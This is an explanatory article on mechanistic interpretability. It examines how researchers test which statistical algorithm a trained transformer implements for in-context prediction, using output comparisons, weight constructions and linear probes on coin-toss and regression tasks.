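# How to find out what algorithm a trained transformer computes, and why it can predict better than classical statistical methods

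## What it means to ask which algorithm a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text or a series of measurements, and predicts something about it, usually the next item. The design dates from 2017 and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People write a transformer's training procedure and the arithmetic of its layers, but the rule it uses to get from input to prediction is produced by training, which adjusts a large set of numbers called weights. Training doesn't produce a description of that rule, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work one out by studying the computation inside the network. Statistical problems make good test cases because statisticians already have algorithms for them, with known strengths and weaknesses, that can be compared with what the network has learned.

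### Inside a transformer

The input consists of tokens, each one an item from a fixed list: a fragment of a word in a language model, a zero or a one in a model of coin tosses. The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) that also carries information about the token's position. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel: each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

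$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. Since each step is an addition, the final vector is a sum of contributions from separate components. A researcher can therefore remove one term and see what changes, which is a large part of why this kind of study is possible.

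Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. From the residual stream, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Its output, before a final linear map, is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

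where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well key $j$ matches the query. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so the head selects positions whose keys match the query and averages their values. The limit $j \le i$, the causal mask, keeps the network from simply looking up the token it is supposed to predict.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) reduces attention to two instructions, select and aggregate, in a small programming language called RASP. *Tracr* (2023) gives an example with the values 10, 20 and 30, in which a position that selects only the first value gets 10 and one that selects the first two gets their average, 15. Real attention heads use graded weights rather than a yes or no, but the simplification is useful.

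The MLP applies the same function, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, to the vector $h$ at each position, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and vectors $b_1, b_2$ are learned weights. It has no access to the vectors at other positions, so it can combine information from several tokens only after attention has brought that information to one position.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how poorly these probabilities predicted the tokens that came next. For tokens, the usual measure is log loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. When the target is a number, researchers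 often use squared loss, $(\hat y - y)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $y$ is the true value.

### Learning from the data in the input

A trained transformer can adapt to the data in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the input can pose a learning problem, in which the network has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples and then use it on a new case. This is a stronger claim than saying that the output changes with the input, which is true of any predictor.

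Researchers can set up such problems deliberately. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop in which researchers clear the network's context, draw a task at random, generate a sequence from that task, adjust the weights to predict the sequence better, and repeat with a new task. For coin tosses, a task is a coin with a particular bias, meaning its probability of heads. The network is given the tosses but not the bias. The task family is the set of data sources from which the training tasks come, together with the prior, which is the probability of drawing each source.

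The natural yardstick is the Bayes predictor, which has full knowledge of the task family but not of the current task. Write $\tau$ for the task and $x_{1:t}$ for the data so far. Its prediction is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid x_{1:t})\, d\tau, \qquad p(\tau \mid x_{1:t}) \propto p(x_{1:t} \mid \tau)\, p(\tau).$$

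The right-hand formula weights each task by its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced the data. The left-hand formula averages the tasks' predictions using those weights. Under log loss, this average is the best prediction when tasks come from the family, and training on that loss pushes a network towards it. Under squared loss, the best single-number prediction is the mean of that averaged distribution.

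Some prior is unavoidable, because finite data alone never determine the next value. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which continues with 5 if the rule is counting and with 29 if it is a certain fourth-degree polynomial. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so preferring 5 means considering one kind of rule more probable before seeing any data.

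Two quantities measure how well a predictor does, and they are easy to mix up. Regret is its expected loss in excess of a predictor that knows the true source of the current data, here the coin's actual bias. Even the Bayes predictor has regret, since four tosses reveal a bias only roughly. The gap to Bayes is the expected loss in excess of the Bayes predictor for the training task family. In the notation of Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, with $r_{\mathrm{TF}}$ the regret of a transformer and $r_B$ that of the Bayes predictor after $t$ tokens,

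$$\Delta(t) = r_{\mathrm{TF}}(t) - r_B(t).$$

High regret with a small gap means the problem is hard. A large gap means the network has left something on the table.

### Three heads in four tosses

Suppose a coin shows three heads in four tosses. What is the probability of heads on the fifth?

The raw frequency is 3/4, or 0.75. If the family contains every bias between 0 and 1 with equal density, the integral above equals (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), known as Laplace's rule or the add-one rule. It gives 4/6, about 0.667.

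Now suppose the family contains only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, equally likely. The 0.8 coin produces a given sequence of three heads and one tail with probability $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$, and the 0.2 coin with probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$. The ratio is 16 to 1. So the 0.8 coin gets weight 16/17, the other gets 1/17, and the prediction is

$$\tfrac{16}{17} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17} \times 0.2 = \tfrac{13}{17} \approx 0.765.$$

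With the same data, one prior gives an estimate below the raw frequency and the other gives one above it. The predictor whose prior matches the task family predicts better. The table shows the expected extra log loss on the fifth toss, in bits, compared with the Bayes predictor for each family.

| Predicted probability of heads | Any bias equally likely | Bias 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (raw frequency) | 0.025 | 0.001 |
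| 4/6 (uniform prior) | 0 | 0.033 |
| 13/17 (two-coin prior) | 0.036 | 0 |

The raw frequency does nearly as well as the best predictor in the right-hand column, but only by luck. After four heads in four tosses, it would put the probability of heads at 1, and a tail on the next toss would mean a loss of infinitely many bits. After the same four heads, the uniform prior gives 5/6. The two-coin prior gives just under 0.8 and never exceeds 0.8, however long the run of heads.

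"Better" here also means better on average over the family. Suppose the coin is the 0.2 one and the three heads were a fluke. The prediction of 13/17 has a regret of about 1.03 bits and the prediction of 4/6 only about 0.66, so the wrong prior gives the better prediction for this coin. Feder and Urbanke show more generally that the gap to Bayes can be negative when some of the source's parameters are held fixed. A report that a network "beats Bayes" may mean only that it did better for particular parameter values.

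### Function, steps, components

We can know exactly what a transformer outputs for every input without knowing how it computes those outputs. Researchers usually separate these questions using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to trained networks. The first level is the input-output function, the second is the sequence of steps that computes it, and the third is the components that carry out those steps, which in a transformer are particular heads and MLPs. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that together do a particular job. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and uses what followed them.

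Take the mean of 2, 4 and 9. One procedure adds the numbers and divides: 15/3 = 5. Another keeps a running mean and corrects it as each number arrives,

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - m_{t-1}}{t},$$

which goes from 2 to 3 to 5. The outputs agree for every possible list, so no test of outputs will separate the two procedures. The intermediate values might, since the running version passes through 3 and the sum does not. In a transformer even that clue is treacherous. A head that weights all available positions equally will also produce a 3 at the second position, simply because 3 is the mean of the two numbers available there. What distinguishes the running version is that the third position's answer depends on that 3. To find out, someone has to change the 3 and see whether the 5 moves.

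The add-one rule for coins can likewise run in more than one way. Ortega and colleagues draw it as a machine whose state is a pair of counts, heads and tails, with each toss moving the machine to a neighbouring state. A transformer could do without any such running tally. Put a start marker before the four tosses and let one head give equal weight, 1/5, to the marker and to each toss. If a toss of heads has value 1 and everything else 0, the head's average is $a = 3/5$. Let a second coordinate of the value vectors record the weight on the marker, $s = 1/5$. Then

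$$\frac{a + s}{1 + s} = \frac{4/5}{6/5} = \frac{4}{6},$$

and the same expression equals the add-one rule for any number of heads and tosses. The MLP's part is to approximate that expression. For the two-coin family the head could stay exactly as it is, since $a$ and $s$ together determine both counts; only the MLP's function would have to change.

Feder and Urbanke propose a general version of this division of labour, in which attention selects and accumulates the relevant statistics and the MLP learns the estimator that the prior determines. They offer it as a hypothesis about mechanism, and warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

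The warning is justified because matching outputs are weak evidence that two algorithms are the same. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls matching outputs the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many algorithms compute any given function on a finite set of inputs. The evidence is even weaker in practice because nobody tests every input. For example, after two heads and two tails, the raw frequency and both Bayes predictors all give exactly 1/2, although they are different functions.

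At the other extreme, anyone with the weights can write out every multiplication and addition the network performs on an input, but this complete trace is nearly useless. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but is neither concise nor illuminating. A useful answer has to be much shorter than the trace and still describe it accurately.

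How much shorter is partly a matter of judgement. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases where people can reasonably disagree on whether two programs implement the same algorithm, and chains of tiny modifications that turn one algorithm into a quite different one with no obvious point where the change happens. Neural networks make the judgement harder because they blur the line between the steps and the machinery that performs them, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The claim that "the network computes a running mean" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies which intermediate values must exist, where, and what must depend on them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion over whether separately trained networks learn the same solution comes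 from comparisons that failed to keep the levels apart.

The first question is which procedure the network has learned. When the network predicts better than a classical method, the second question is which method it outperforms and on data from which task family.

The two questions need separate answers. Loss depends only on outputs, so the counting machine and the attention version of the add-one rule have exactly the same accuracy wherever both work as designed. Their advantage over the raw frequency comes from the prior, so knowing which of them a network uses cannot explain it. The steps matter when the inputs differ from the training data. An MLP that approximates the add-one expression well for up to a hundred tosses may do so badly for ten thousand, where the weight on the start marker is almost zero, while a machine that keeps exact counts would still be accurate.

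## Comparing the model's outputs with candidate algorithms

The cheapest way to narrow down what a network has learned is to compare its predictions with those of algorithms that people already understand. Agreement cannot establish which steps the network takes, but disagreement can rule an algorithm out. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a task whose best possible predictor someone can calculate, and train a network on it.
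2. List candidate algorithms, including some weak ones.
3. Run the network and the candidates on the same inputs and measure the distance between their predictions.
4. Look for inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and compare again there.

Step 3 measures the distance between predictions because different algorithms can have the same loss. If the true value is 1.5, an algorithm that predicts 1.4 and one that predicts 1.6 have the same squared loss. The distance to one candidate also has to be compared with the distances to the others. If a network's predictions lie within 0.01 of every candidate's, their closeness to any one candidate means little.

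Most work of this kind uses linear regression. The input holds pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is roughly $w \cdot x_i$ for a weight vector $w$ that changes from one input sequence to the next. A new $x$ follows, and the network must predict its $y$. Zhao explains that linear regression is chosen because its statistically natural answers are known. Least squares picks the $w$ with the smallest sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, and when the weights and the noise both follow Gaussian distributions, ridge with the right penalty is the Bayes predictor. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

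### Two small datasets

Take the simplest case, $y = wx$ with a single weight. Write $S = \sum x_i^2$ and $b = \sum x_i y_i$. The three estimates are

$$\hat w_{\text{least squares}} = \frac{b}{S}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{b}{S + \lambda}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{one step}} = \eta\, b,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $\eta$ is the learning rate, for one gradient step from $w = 0$ on the error $\tfrac12\sum (w x_i - y_i)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 1/6$:

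| Data $(x, y)$ | $S$ | $b$ | Least squares | Ridge | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| (1, 2), (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the dataset in the top row, ridge and the gradient step make the same prediction for every query, so a network that outputs $1.333x$ could be using either. Their predictions differ in the bottom row. In the formulas, ridge divides by a number that depends on the data, while the gradient step multiplies by a number fixed in advance, and the two methods agree whenever $S = 5$, whatever the $y$ values are. Testing the network on more datasets with $S = 5$ therefore wouldn't show which one it uses.

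This can easily happen by accident. If the inputs are random and the examples far outnumber the weights, $S$ (in several dimensions, the matrix $X^\top X$) varies little between datasets relative to its size. One well-tuned gradient step then gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on almost all of the test set. To tell the two apart, researchers have to search for unusual inputs.

### A transformer that matches least squares

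In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues set up the experiment that most later work copies. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noiseless linear functions of 20 variables, drawing new inputs and a new weight vector $w$ for each sequence. Training took 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each. They compared the transformer's error with that of least squares, which is optimal here, and with two weaker methods: averaging the $y$ values of the nearest neighbours, and estimating $w$ by the average of $y_i x_i$.

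On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, far below the weaker methods. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. Training used 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of these for each test sequence would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also varied the query while holding the examples fixed, and found that the prediction changed almost exactly as a linear function with the right weights would. Predictions stayed accurate for queries up to twice the usual size and worsened slowly beyond that.

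The experiment established that the network computes something close to the least-squares function on this kind of data. Many algorithms would produce nearly the same outputs, including solving the equations directly, taking many gradient steps, and running ridge regression with a tiny penalty. But the transformer was doing much more than taking one gradient step from zero, since that step (with a suitable learning rate) gives exactly the average of $y_i x_i$, which the experiment ruled out.

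### One attention layer, one gradient step

A few months later, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) made a specific proposal about the steps. It used linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation, so the weight on position $i$ is just the dot product of query and key. Each token holds a whole pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the final token holds the new input $x_q$ with a zero in place of its $y$.

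The construction is short. Choose the weights so that each token's key and query are its $x$ part and its value is $-y$, and multiply the output by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The layer then adds the following to the empty slot:

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q) \;=\; -\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_q .$$

The bracket is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero on the average squared error, and flipping the sign gives that vector's prediction. With the data (1, 2), (2, 3), a query of $x_q = 3$ and $\eta/N = 1/6$, the attention scores are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the labels gives 6 and 18, which add up to 24. A sixth of that is 4, which equals $1.333 \times 3$, although the layer never explicitly computes the weight 1.333.

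The same layer also changes the labels of the examples, from 2 and 3 to the leftover errors 0.667 and 0.333. Another layer of the same design takes its step on these errors, raising the implied weight by 0.222 to 1.556. So a stack of $K$ layers can take $K$ gradient steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear layers on noiseless problems with 10 variables and 10 examples, and compared them with the construction on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions agreed closely, as did their sensitivity to changes in the query. After a simple rescaling, the trained weight matrices matched the handwritten ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, the two predictors deteriorated together. This is good evidence that the trained layers used the construction's algorithm rather than least squares, which would still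 have solved these noiseless problems exactly.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single linear layer can do no better than one gradient step, so a match should be expected whenever training succeeds. The match was looser with more layers. Deeper networks predicted better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, so von Oswald and colleagues added a candidate, GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for the shape of the error surface. GD++ fitted a five-layer network almost perfectly, but only after they tuned ten numbers, two for each layer, and that flexibility makes the fit weaker evidence. Restoring the softmax also made the match worse. One softmax head could not match a gradient step, though two heads came closer.

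### Newton's method and the pace of improvement

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, returned to a full transformer of Garg's design and argued that it was too fast for gradient descent. Their alternative was an iterative form of Newton's method, which builds up an estimate $m$ of $1/S$ by repeating

$$m \leftarrow 2m - S m^2$$

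and multiplies the result by $b$ (in several dimensions, $m$ and $S$ are matrices). For the data (1, 2), (2, 3), starting from $m = 1/6$, the successive estimates of $w$ are 1.333, 1.556 and 1.599. Gradient descent with rate 1/6 gives 1.333, 1.556, 1.593 and 1.599 on its way to 1.6.

The same numbers appear in both lists because each Newton iteration squares the remaining relative error (1/6, then 1/36, then 1/1296), while each gradient step multiplies it by 1/6. From this start, $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the answer that gradient descent reaches after $2^k$ steps. Comparing final outputs cannot separate the two methods, so the evidence has to come from how quickly the answer improves from layer to layer.

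Fu and colleagues refitted the network's final readout separately at every layer to get a prediction from each one. For each layer, they then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, gave errors most similar to the network's. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose steadily, by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

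Another test used inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which slowed gradient descent so much that it needed 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on easy data. This rules out plain gradient descent of the kind in von Oswald's construction, because at one step per layer a 12-layer network can take only 12 steps.

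The experiment identifies a rate of improvement but doesn't single out Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. BFGS, a different second-order method, also kept pace with the layers. They add in a footnote that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order speed too. By then the dispute was partly about names, since a gradient descent modified to correct for curvature and an approximate Newton's method may be the same calculation.

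The match may also not extend to all inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with adversarial inputs, which are examples deliberately altered to cause a wrong prediction. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and even between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. If two models computed the same function, an input that fooled one would fool the other, so networks that agree on ordinary regression data can evidently behave quite differently on other inputs.

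### What a construction proves

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a layer perform a gradient step, and Fu and colleagues did the same for Newton's method, with one iteration per layer plus eight layers for setup and readout. Such constructions prove that the architecture can run the algorithm, but they don't show that training finds those weights. Fu's trained network progressed about three times as fast per layer as the construction, so it must have been doing something else.

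*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most extensive constructions. It specifies transformer weights that implement least squares, ridge regression, the Lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) and gradient descent on small neural networks. It also constructs transformers that choose among algorithms. One fits ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples, tests each fit on the rest, and uses the best one. Another first calculates a summary of the data, for instance to determine whether the labels call for regression or classification.

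They also trained an ordinary transformer on regression tasks with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. After 20 examples, this one network came close to the Bayes predictor at both levels and beat ridge with any single fixed penalty. The Bayes predictor for such a mixture averages the two ridge predictions, just as it averaged the two coins. Once the noise level is obvious, averaging gives nearly the same answer as selecting one of the two, so we can't tell from the outputs whether the network learned to select an algorithm by validation. The trained network also could not have contained the constructions exactly, because they use a simpler function in place of softmax.

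Theorists have since proved more about what training reaches, at least in simplified models. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists some of these results. Training a single linear attention layer on regression converges to the best solution. With the best weights, a network that applies one linear layer repeatedly carries out several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. Softmax attention with several heads learns ridge regression when the tasks share a common structure.

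The choice of components matters as well. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, points out that gradient descent looks natural for attention because attention can multiply and add, whereas solving for least squares directly requires a division. Layer normalisation, which most of the simplified models omit, supplies one, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose a layer produces the four entries

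$$(V,\; \epsilon c,\; -\epsilon c,\; -V),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the inputs, $\epsilon$ is very small and $c$ is the quantity to divide. The standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalising turns $\epsilon c$ into $\sqrt2\,\epsilon c/V$, and the network has divided by $V$.

With this trick, two layers are enough to compute the least-squares line for one input variable. Hagiwara reports that a trained network mainly used this direct calculation rather than gradient steps, although part of the network remained unexplained. A follow-up paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), attributes the unexplained part to the construction's assumption that the number of examples is large. Hagiwara removed the assumption by adding a mask that keeps the query out of the averages, and reports that the trained network uses the revised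 version. Both experiments favoured this kind of result, because the training target was the least-squares answer itself and a penalty on the size of the weights pushed the network towards a sparse solution. Still, they undercut any general claim that transformers do regression by gradient descent. Transformers with only linear attention do something like it, but they may not need to if they also have a way to divide.

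### Checking the construction against the trained network

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) also extends the comparison beyond regression and beyond outputs. It studies sequences of symbols in which each new symbol depends on one earlier symbol, at a randomly chosen distance back. A fixed table gives the probability of each possible new symbol given that earlier one. The probabilities of the distances change with every sequence, so the network has to infer them from its input.

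The Bayes predictor has no simple formula here, but simulation can approximate it. One step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for quantities that must stay positive and sum to one, needs less computation. It starts by treating all distances as equally likely, then divides the credit for each observed symbol among them. If the observed symbol had probability 0.6 given the symbol one place back and 0.2 given the symbol two places back, the first distance gets 0.75 of the credit and the second gets 0.25. The method adds up each distance's credit over the sequence, and a softmax turns the totals into estimated probabilities for the distances.

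D'Angelo and Flammarion implemented this with three attention layers. If the first layer's attention scores are the logarithms of the table's entries, softmax turns them into exactly these shares of credit. The second layer averages the shares over the sequence. The third layer mixes the earlier symbols, using the estimated probabilities as its attention weights.

The construction therefore predicts the internals of a trained network as well as its outputs. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks from scratch and found that their accuracy tracked that of the construction across sequence lengths, including on long sequences, where the one-step method falls short of the Bayes predictor. The trained networks' attention maps had the same pattern of high and low entries as the construction's, and the first layer's weights, passed through a softmax, closely matched the true table.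 This match is much better evidence about the network's steps than accuracy alone, since there is no reason to expect a network using an unrelated method to store the table there. However, the set-up favoured the construction, because each layer had a single head and the loss covered only the last symbol.

For a five-layer network, the only evidence about the algorithm was accuracy, which was close to that of two mirror-descent steps. The paper calls this "a performance comparison, not a convergence or optimality claim". On long sequences, some of the networks did better than two steps, so they may well have learned a different method.

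### Do language models do this?

Researchers trained all of these networks on the same kind of problem they later tested them on, whereas language models train on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the literature had not clearly separated two claims: that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task, and that the weights produced by training on text do so. Constructions and regression experiments support only the first, weaker claim.

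Shen and colleagues object to the stronger claim partly because of the model's weights. If von Oswald's construction were scaled up to the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. Shen and colleagues also point out that a gradient step on a batch of examples ignores their order, while a language model's answers can change considerably when someone shuffles the examples in its prompt. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context answers were more sensitive to order than fine-tuning was, even with variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence.

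Finally, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for fine-tuning by gradient descent, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order overlapped more with each other than with the lists from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples to match what the model did from a few in its prompt. On a news dataset, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512.

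The arguments from sparsity and order are less damaging than they look. The sparsity argument depends on a choice of coordinates. If we rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the computation stays the same but nearly all the zeros disappear. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices matter. The order argument rules out more than Shen and colleagues need it to, because least squares also ignores order, as does the Bayes predictor when the examples are independent. It shows that the language model doesn't carry out any order-independent method exactly, but the model could still be approximating one.

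The fine-tuning comparison is the most direct test, and it is strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It applies less directly to the constructions, which describe a small linear model that exists only in the activations and changes as the input passes through the layers. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the network or near the top, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights, and that a claim covering all models and all tasks may have been too strong a target. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". None of these results shows that a language model runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and the people who proposed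 the mechanism had demonstrated it only for small networks trained on regression.

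## Reading intermediate results from the activations

Algorithms with the same outputs can differ in their intermediate values, as the two ways of computing a mean do, so the next step is to examine the network's activations, the vectors in its residual stream. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) describes a simple case. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$, the input contains one example, $(x, y) = (2, 6)$, and the query is $x = 5$. One method divides 6 by 2 to get $w = 3$, then multiplies by 5. Another divides 5 by 2 to get 2.5, then multiplies by 6. Both give 15, but a network using the second method doesn't need to represent $w$.

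### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the trained network on thousands of inputs and record the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position. For each input they also calculate $z$, the quantity they are looking for. They fit a formula $\hat z = a \cdot h + c$ to most of these pairs and test it on the rest, without changing the network's own weights. The score is often

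$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat z)^2}{\sum (z - \bar z)^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $z$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Fitting a separate probe at each layer shows where the quantity first becomes readable.

Most early probes targeted properties of language, such as a word's part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that work and its shortcomings, which also apply to probes for algorithms.

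### When the probe does the work

The gradient-descent layer described earlier ended with the query, 3, and the prediction, 4, in the same vector (apart from a sign). A probe that can divide would recover the weight, 1.333, by dividing 4 by 3, even though the layer never computed it. This is a good reason to prefer a linear probe, which can't divide.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

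A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is very weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

The control has to be hard in the same way as the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so memorising each word's tag is the best strategy there. For a numerical quantity, researchers can instead shuffle the values of $z$ among the training inputs, refit the probe and check that it fails.

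Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. For coin tosses, an untrained attention head typically gives every position nearly equal weight, so its output already contains the fraction of tosses that landed heads. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from a network trained to generate molecules and 0.581 from an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared the language model BERT with 100 randomly reset copies. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

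### Regression quantities, layer by layer

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, set the pattern for using probes to identify a statistical algorithm. They began with the outputs of their main network, which had 16 layers and learned noiseless linear functions of eight variables. They compared its predictions with those of nearest neighbours, one gradient step on all the examples, a single pass of gradient descent over the examples one at a time, ridge regression and least squares. They also fitted a weight vector to the network's predictions and compared it with each algorithm's weights.

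Least squares was the closest match on both measures, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Least squares conventionally picks the shortest, and the network's predictions matched those of that vector. When Akyürek and colleagues added different amounts of noise, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights, which is the penalty the Bayes predictor uses.

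The best-matching algorithm also depended on the network's depth, even within the same family of regression tasks. On noiseless data, a one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues used problems with four variables and probed for the vector $X^\top y$, which is the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the examples, and for the least-squares weights $w$. Each probe took a weighted average of the activations across positions, using the same learned weights for every input, and passed it to either a linear formula or a two-layer MLP. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ starting around layer 7 and $w$ starting around layer 12. We would expect this order because the formula for $w$ uses $X^\top y$.

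The MLP probe did better than the linear one, so the probe may have been doing the calculation itself. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another network on a task where every weight was always 1, then gave it data with varying weights. Probes did much worse on this network. But the control network had no reason to combine information from the examples, so this result doesn't show how much of the calculation the MLP probe did in the main experiment. The gap between the layer where $X^\top y$ became readable and the later one where $w$ did is better evidence that the probe wasn't computing $w$ itself. If the probe could work out $w$ from $X^\top y$, $w$ should have been readable near layer 7, unless some other ingredient was still missing.

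Neither quantity distinguishes between the leading candidates, since gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct solution all use $X^\top y$ and end at or near $w$. A probe for Newton's running estimate of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ would have been more informative, because plain gradient descent doesn't need that estimate. Akyürek and colleagues called their probing evidence preliminary and didn't test whether changing either quantity changed the prediction.

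### Correlated quantities

Kantamneni and colleagues set out four criteria for saying that a network uses a method with a particular intermediate quantity:

1. A probe can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that represent it better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains most of the variation in some activation vector, which they test by running the probe in reverse, from quantity to activations.
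4. Replacing the activations with ones that encode a different value changes the output as the method implies.

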